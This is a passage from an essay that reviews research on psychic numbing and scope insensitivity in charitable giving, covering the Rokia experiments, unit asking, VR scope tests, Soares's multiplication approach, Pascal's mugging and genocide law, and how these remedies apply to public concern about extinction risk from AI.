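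People may also distrust those who warn them. Leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown, but in a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in such leaders. Almost the same share were concerned about human survival, so this distrust has not prevented widespread worry. Distrust may even add to the worry, because these leaders are building the technology.

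The danger may feel distant because nobody has experienced it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks it will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He points out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. This also fits the exit polls, since a data centre is much easier to see than a future superintelligence. If Jain is right, people could start to treat AI as a priority after a visible accident that killed relatively few people. An account based on numbers alone would not predict this, because the accident would not change how many people are at risk of extinction.

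People who take the danger seriously may still see nothing useful they can do. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press, in the story Fortune published, that his main worry about AI was losing his job. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to wipe out humanity. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. If he is right about how little influence he has, this is not pseudo-inefficacy.

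This explanation fits the pattern in the polls better than numbing does. One person's donation would barely change the risk, so a selfish person would rather leave the expense to others. The same person could sensibly support a law that made every AI company meet safety standards, because the law would achieve much more than their own donation would. We would then expect broad support for regulation and little personal sacrifice. Americans clearly support regulation, but it is less clear how much they sacrifice. It is also hard to explain why voters who want regulation don't rank AI higher when choosing between candidates. Perhaps they see little difference between the candidates on AI, or think other problems are more urgent.

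Some people may avoid the subject because it is unpleasant. PauseAI describes denial and compartmentalisation, in which people accept an idea but keep it apart from the rest of their lives. Polls are a poor test of this, because the interviewer raises the subject that people would otherwise avoid. People express high concern when asked about extinction but almost never mention AI when they name problems for themselves. Avoidance would produce this gap, but it could also appear if people were preoccupied with everyday concerns such as food prices.

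Trust in the authorities is a less convincing explanation. People might leave the problem to the government if they thought officials were dealing with it, but few Americans seem to think so. In the survey described by Labow, 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than favored either party. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

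People may instead be waiting for one another. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which smoke entered a room. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it. In groups of three, someone reported it only 38% of the time. If each member had been as likely to act as a person alone, that figure would have been about 98%. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people feeling less responsible in a group and taking others' apparent calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

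The bystander effect is easy to confuse with numbing when the danger is extinction, because everyone who might die is also someone who could help prevent it. An experiment could separate the two by varying the number of people in danger while telling every participant that only a hundred people would receive the appeal for help. If concern still did not rise with the number in danger, the presence of other potential helpers could not explain it.

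## Whether deliberate reasoning can correct for numbing

People who notice that their concern doesn't keep up with a death toll can try to feel more, perhaps by looking at photographs of the victims. They can also accept that their feelings won't grow and judge by the numbers, or support laws and institutions that work regardless of what anyone feels. A method that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the others. For example, a film may make people cry without making them care more about a thousand deaths than about ten. A law that counts every life equally may also leave everyone as numb as before.

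### Trying to feel more

Slovic describes some attempts to make large numbers vivid. Campaigners piled 38,000 pairs of shoes outside the US Capitol, one for each person killed with a handgun in a year, and pupils at a school in Tennessee collected six million paper clips for a Holocaust memorial. He doesn't report whether either display changed what people felt or did.

Stronger feelings don't always lead to larger gifts. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read about 20 kindergarten children from poor families who needed Christmas presents. Some also saw a picture of one child, imagined that child getting nothing on Christmas Day, and described the child's face and feelings. These participants reported more distress and sympathy than people who had read only about the group, but didn't offer significantly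 more money.

Asking people to rate their feelings before they decided how much to give raised the average offer from $46.18 to $59.53. But every appeal was for 20 children, so the experiment can't show whether paying attention to feelings makes people more sensitive to the number of children.

In *Framing Effects in Persuasive Messaging*, Garinther (2021) tested whether wording can make a group seem more human. Students felt more sympathy for a group described as 15 individuals who worked for a small accounting company than for one described as a small accounting company made up of 15 people. But similar wording about refugees raised neither donations nor the motivation to help.

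### Teaching people about the bias

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) is the best-known attempt to correct donors by making them think. In each of its four studies, people around a university in Pennsylvania earned $5 for an unrelated task and then read an appeal from Save the Children. One version showed Rokia, a seven-year-old girl whom later experiments also used. The other gave statistics, such as three million people facing hunger in Zambia. People could donate any of their $5 by putting it in an envelope.

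In the first study, half of the 121 participants began with a short lesson on how people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with the rescue of Jessica McClure as an example. The lesson cut the average gift to Rokia by more than half but hardly changed the average for the statistical victims.

Small and colleagues then worried that participants might have read "more strongly" as "too strongly". In the second study, all 99 participants received the lesson, but half were told instead that people react *less* strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, but with only about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

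The third study, with 159 people, replaced the lesson with a third version of the appeal, which put the statistics beside Rokia's story. The money would still go to Rokia, but people who saw this version gave less than people who saw only her story. In the fourth, 165 people first answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings. Those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia about half as much.

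| Study | What people read or did first | Average gift to Rokia | Average gift to statistical victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| 1 | Lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| 2 | Lesson: "more" to specific people | $1.00 | $1.12 |
| 2 | Lesson: "less" to statistics | $1.37 | $1.43 |
| 3 | One appeal alone | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| 3 | Rokia's story with the statistics | $1.43 | not tested |
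| 4 | Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| 4 | Arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The fourth study had no group that skipped both tasks, so it can't show whether doing arithmetic lowered donations to Rokia or thinking about feelings raised them.

The lesson worked in the sense that it made donors more consistent. A dollar probably does about as much good whether the letter describes one hungry child or millions, so a consistent donor would give the same in response to either, and people who had read the lesson nearly did. But they became consistent by giving less to Rokia, and the average gift across both appeals fell from $2.00 to $1.31. Small and colleagues wrote that insight here "seems to breed callousness". They also pointed out that no one knows the correct amount to give, so people can't tell from consistency alone whether they should give more to the statistical victims or less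 to the identified one.

That may be too strong, because the lesson had no significant effect on how upset or sympathetic people said they were. They may have felt much the same about Rokia but stopped treating that feeling as a reason to give.

### When there is nothing to correct

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated research by Small and colleagues and found no advantage for the identified victim. Identification explained none of the variation in donations, and the data rule out a share much above 0.3%. In Small and colleagues' first study, it explained about 6%. The new result agrees with Maier and others' reanalysis of earlier experiments, which found almost no effect after allowing for publication bias. If people give no more to an identified victim such as Rokia than to anyone else, there is no bias for teaching about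 the effect to correct.

The original results are hard to attribute to a single lucky sample. In three separate studies, people gave Rokia more than $2 on average when they saw her alone and had neither read the lesson nor done arithmetic. The other 12 groups gave an average of between $1.00 and $1.54. But the groups were small, and the replication makes it doubtful that the pattern is general.

Some independent evidence supports the claim that thinking lowers gifts to a single victim. In *Thinking, good and bad?*, Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022) ran two studies, in Israel and Sweden, in which people either received guidance on how to think about their decision or were just told to think hard. According to *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, deliberation made people more sensitive to the number of victims, but only by reducing gifts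 to a single child, without increasing gifts to multiple victims.

Other kinds of thinking can increase giving. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) asked Americans how much of a $100 prize they might win they would give to an effective charity. Some first read an argument based on Peter Singer's drowning child thought experiment, which also gave reasons not to favour people nearby. Others saw a picture of a needy child, and a third group read no appeal.

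People gave an average of $35.66 with no appeal, $41.83 after the argument and $45.51 after the picture. The researchers, who included Singer and Slovic, called the effect of the argument significant, but they used a one-tailed test. On a two-tailed test, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in fourteen. The more secure result is that adding the argument to the picture did not noticeably reduce donations, which averaged $47.40 when the argument came first and $43.94 when the picture came first. If reasoning generally drove out sympathy, the combined appeals should have raised less than the picture alone.

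Small and colleagues themselves expected that deliberation would sometimes make people more generous. They describe an experiment in which participants decided which AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. Liberals distracted by another task gave less help to patients they blamed for their own infection than to other patients. Those who had time to think helped both groups equally, so deliberation can correct for too little sympathy as well as too much.

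The evidence therefore supports only a narrow version of the claim that deliberation makes people callous. Where a single victim does attract more donations, deliberation may remove that advantage without increasing donations to anyone else. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people who reason about giving will give less.

### Facts that work without being counted

Giving people reasons to donate is different from getting them to respond to numbers. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, compared several appeals for a charity that gives cash directly to poor people. In their first experiment, a recipient's story, a philosophical argument, facts about the programme's results and two perspective-taking exercises all raised donations, and the story raised them most.

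A further test varied the facts, describing either a highly effective programme or one that had barely helped. The average donation was about the same for both. The figures may have made the charity seem serious or well run, but people don't appear to have used them to judge how much good it did.

Reinstein and Bergh (2020), in *Empathic and Numerate Giving*, also found that donors responded little to information about effectiveness. Across six experiments, pictures of victims made people more likely to donate, but information about what the charity achieved had no effect.

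### Putting cases side by side

People give more weight to numbers when they can compare cases. In three online experiments with 1,348 participants, reported in *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving*, Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021) showed each participant several appeals to help groups of one to 12 people. Donations were larger for larger groups, whether the appeals came in ascending or random order and whether or not participants saw an overview of them first.

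This is good evidence that people think larger groups deserve more, but weaker evidence that comparison would help the victims of a real disaster, because someone usually has to present a smaller disaster alongside it when people decide. Comparison may also reduce total donations. Kogut and Ritov's donors gave less when they saw a single child and a group together than when they saw only the child.

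*Unit asking*, which Christopher Hsee and colleagues introduced in 2013, builds a comparison into one appeal. The fundraiser first asks donors how much they would hypothetically give to help one child, then how much they would give to help all 20. Donors who have just offered $10 for one child may find it awkward to offer $10 for 20 children.

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* tested the method several times, always with hypothetical money, and it roughly doubled donations each time. In the first study, people offered an average of $47.09 when asked only about the 20 children and $89.92 when asked about one child first. The averages were $54.78 and $106.30 in the second study, and $41.94 and $78.78 in an appeal for children with cancer.

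However, doubling an offer doesn't make it more sensitive to the number of children in need. If someone would give $45 for either 20 children or 200, and unit asking raises both offers to $90, their scope elasticity is still zero.

*Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) found no evidence in four studies with 2,045 participants that donations rose with the size of the group. Asking about one person first, a method called unit asking, raised donations by an amount that did not depend on how many others there were. Asking about steadily larger groups, up to the full number, raised more money than ordinary unit asking in three of the four studies, but people still did not give more to larger groups.

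In a fifth study, with 537 people, the researchers used the format of a contingent valuation survey, and payments did rise with size however they asked. People may see a donation as a gesture of support and a payment as the price of a specific amount of something. If so, the kind of request matters more than the order of the questions. Unit asking is a promising way to raise money, but it does little to correct for numbing.

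Another approach is to show people the size of the problem. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, gave participants a nine-minute tour of the Amazon rainforest on a tablet or through a virtual-reality headset. The headset group sat in a room at 32°C with 70% humidity and the smell of rain on soil. At the end, a satellite view zoomed out to show how much forest each of two programmes would protect.

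The payment surveys showed that both groups would pay about two-thirds more to protect two and a half times as much forest. The heat, the smell and the headset added almost nothing. Every participant watched one of the two presentations, so the study can't show that either worked better than a written description. Each participant also valued both programmes, which makes it easier to give a higher figure for the larger one. Chung cites a review in which 27 of 59 studies failed the harder test, in which separate groups each value a different size.

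### People who already help strangers

Some people give a lot to strangers, and comparing them with the general public might show whether their generosity comes from reasoning, feeling or both. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the general public. The effective altruists reported giving 15.5% of their income to charity and the organ donors 10.5%, both significantly more than the public.

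The effective altruists tended to be better at reasoning, and the organ donors had more empathy. People with more of either ability were more willing to help distant strangers when this would do more good than helping someone close, and those who had both were often the most willing. This is evidence against the view that impartial concern requires suppressing empathy.

It doesn't follow that lessons in reasoning would make people more impartial. People who have joined a movement devoted to effective giving have probably practised this kind of reasoning, and they know which answers it leads to. Much of the study was also about closeness. In one task, people judged someone who helped a distant stranger instead of doing less good for somebody closer. A person could give the impartial answer and still feel no more for a million strangers than for ten.

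### Multiplying instead of feeling

In his 2014 essay *On Caring*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argued that people shouldn't expect to feel the size of a large problem. They should work out how much they care about one victim and multiply by the number of victims. One of his examples is birds caught in an oil spill. If someone would pay $3 to clean one bird, multiplying gives $6,000 for 2,000 birds and $600,000 for 200,000. Most people can't pay that much, but they can still use the result to judge how important they think the problem is, even if they feel far less concern than the figure implies.

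This method is only as reliable as the value it starts from. The Atlanta shoppers offered an average of $88 to save 200,000 birds, or about 0.04 cents each. Someone who started from that total and divided would conclude that a single bird hardly matters. That person's values would be as consistent as Soares's, and arithmetic can't show whose are right. Soares's starting point seems more reasonable, because people can at least picture one bird. But their response to one victim also depends on how appealing it looks. In Hsee and Rottenstreich's experiment, a cute picture raised the average offer for one panda from $11.67 to $19.49. If those offers were multiplied by a thousand, the picture alone would add $7,820.

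People who try to rely on numbers may also choose the wrong ones. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated earlier research on inefficient giving, using a sample of 1,403 Americans. They confirmed that donors prefer charities with less apparent waste and lower past costs, like to spread their money across projects, and favour people from their own country.

Low past costs can mislead a donor. A charity might have saved its first patients for $1,000 each because they lived near a hospital, but now need $5,000 to save each additional one. Another charity has always spent $3,000 per patient. The first has the better record, but a new gift of $15,000 would save three people there and five at the second. Splitting a gift can also save fewer lives. If one project saves a life for $1,000 and another for $5,000, a donor who divides $10,000 evenly between them saves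 six people instead of ten.

Calculation is least reliable when it combines a tiny probability with an enormous stake. If Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives is right, an action that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives in expectation. By this calculation, the action would do more good than almost anything a donor could do for people alive now. But no one can measure an effect of one in a trillion, or be sure that the action doesn't raise the risk by the same amount.

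Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. In Bostrom's telling, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a huge reward the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks he is to be paid, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

One reply is that a promise becomes less believable as it grows. If a reward ten times as large is ten times less likely, promising more doesn't improve the bet. Another is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but that can go wrong when many people act together. If a million people could each lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, together they would lower it by one in a thousand, which is worth eight million lives even without counting future generations. If they each ignored their own contribution because it fell below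 the limit, they would lose that whole benefit.

This objection applies to small contributions and speculative claims. It doesn't justify dismissing extinction as a whole if the risk is anywhere near 5%, the figure Americans typically gave in Coleman and colleagues' surveys, because people wouldn't consider a 5% chance of dying tiny.

People who stop relying on their feelings may also lose the motive to act. Small and colleagues suggest that sympathy for single victims may be useful even though it sends some money to the wrong places, because without it people might give much less. A charity could show Rokia's picture to raise money and then spend it wherever it does the most good. In the first study, letters with her picture raised more than twice as much on average as letters with statistics, but the failed replication makes that advantage doubtful.

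Soares accepted that people would never feel the right amount and thought they should act anyway. To do so, they need some other motive, such as duty or, as Lim and DeSteno's experiments suggest, a belief that their help will work. Lindauer and colleagues' results suggest that an argument can motivate people to give, at least once. None of these studies tested whether that motivation would last for years.

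### Leaving it to the law

Slovic concluded that people can't count on their feelings to stop genocide, because feelings depend on attention and are hard to sustain. He wanted laws and institutions that would compel governments to act once they knew a genocide was happening. People could agree to these laws in advance, so the response wouldn't depend on what they felt about the victims during the genocide.

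The United Nations adopted one such law, the Genocide Convention, in 1948, but the United States took 40 years to ratify it, and then only in a weakened form. Senator William Proxmire gave 3,211 speeches in its favour over 19 years. When the Iraqi government was destroying the country's rural Kurdish population, the Reagan administration sided with Iraq. In Rwanda in 1994, the UN Security Council cut its peacekeeping force from 2,500 to 270 during the killing.

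Slovic took these failures as a reason to design stronger institutions. They also suggest a weakness in his remedy, since the people who must enforce a law may be as numb as everyone else, or have other interests. He quotes the journalist Samantha Power's finding that no American president had ever suffered politically for indifference to genocide, and a government that faces no political consequences for breaking a promise may well break it.

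Institutions can count lives when the task is more routine. American officials who value every life at around $10 million can compare two safety rules without picturing the people each would save. But those officials have a legal duty to do the calculation, and a new safety rule doesn't require a government to send soldiers abroad. The example is therefore stronger evidence that institutions can avoid numbing in ordinary decisions than that they would act in an emergency when voters don't care.

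### Applying the remedies to extinction

Most of these methods start from a single victim or a small group. A photograph of one child can represent some of what extinction would destroy, because each of the eight billion dead would be a particular person. But it can't represent the generations that would never exist, because no one in them could be photographed.

Multiplying from a smaller unit has a similar limit. Coleman and colleagues did something close to unit asking when they asked about a city of a million before asking about the world. This lowered people's risk thresholds but didn't significantly change their priorities. Multiplying up from a city also gives the right answer only if the deaths are all that counts. The world's population would fill 8,000 such cities, but if 7,999 were destroyed, the million people left might rebuild, so losing the last city could matter far more than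 losing the first.

Joint evaluation is easier to apply because people can compare a catastrophe that leaves survivors with one that doesn't. When Schubert and colleagues asked people to do this, most still thought the first 80% of deaths made a greater difference than the last 20%, but reminding them of the long-term consequences changed many answers. Coleman and colleagues' short training in expected value hardly affected people's priorities. These experiments are a better guide than the Rokia experiments because their questions were directly about extinction.

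Showing humanity as a single group might also help. *More for the many* found that people gave more to endangered animals that appeared to move in unison, and to children from one family. But unity also makes people more harshly judge a group they dislike, so this could backfire with people who see humanity as destructive. A film could try to convey the length of the future, as Chung's satellite view conveyed the size of the forest. However, Chung's larger programme was only two and a half times the size of the smaller one, whereas the future could hold more than a million times as many people as are alive now.

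Slovic's case for institutions doesn't depend on finding a representative victim, so it carries over to extinction more easily. But governments can invoke a law against genocide after the first killings, whereas they would have to act on a law against extinction before anyone had died, based on an estimated probability. Lawmakers would have to decide how large a risk is unacceptable, who should estimate it, and whether future generations count. They would have to get these decisions roughly right the first time, because nobody would be left to amend the law if it failed.
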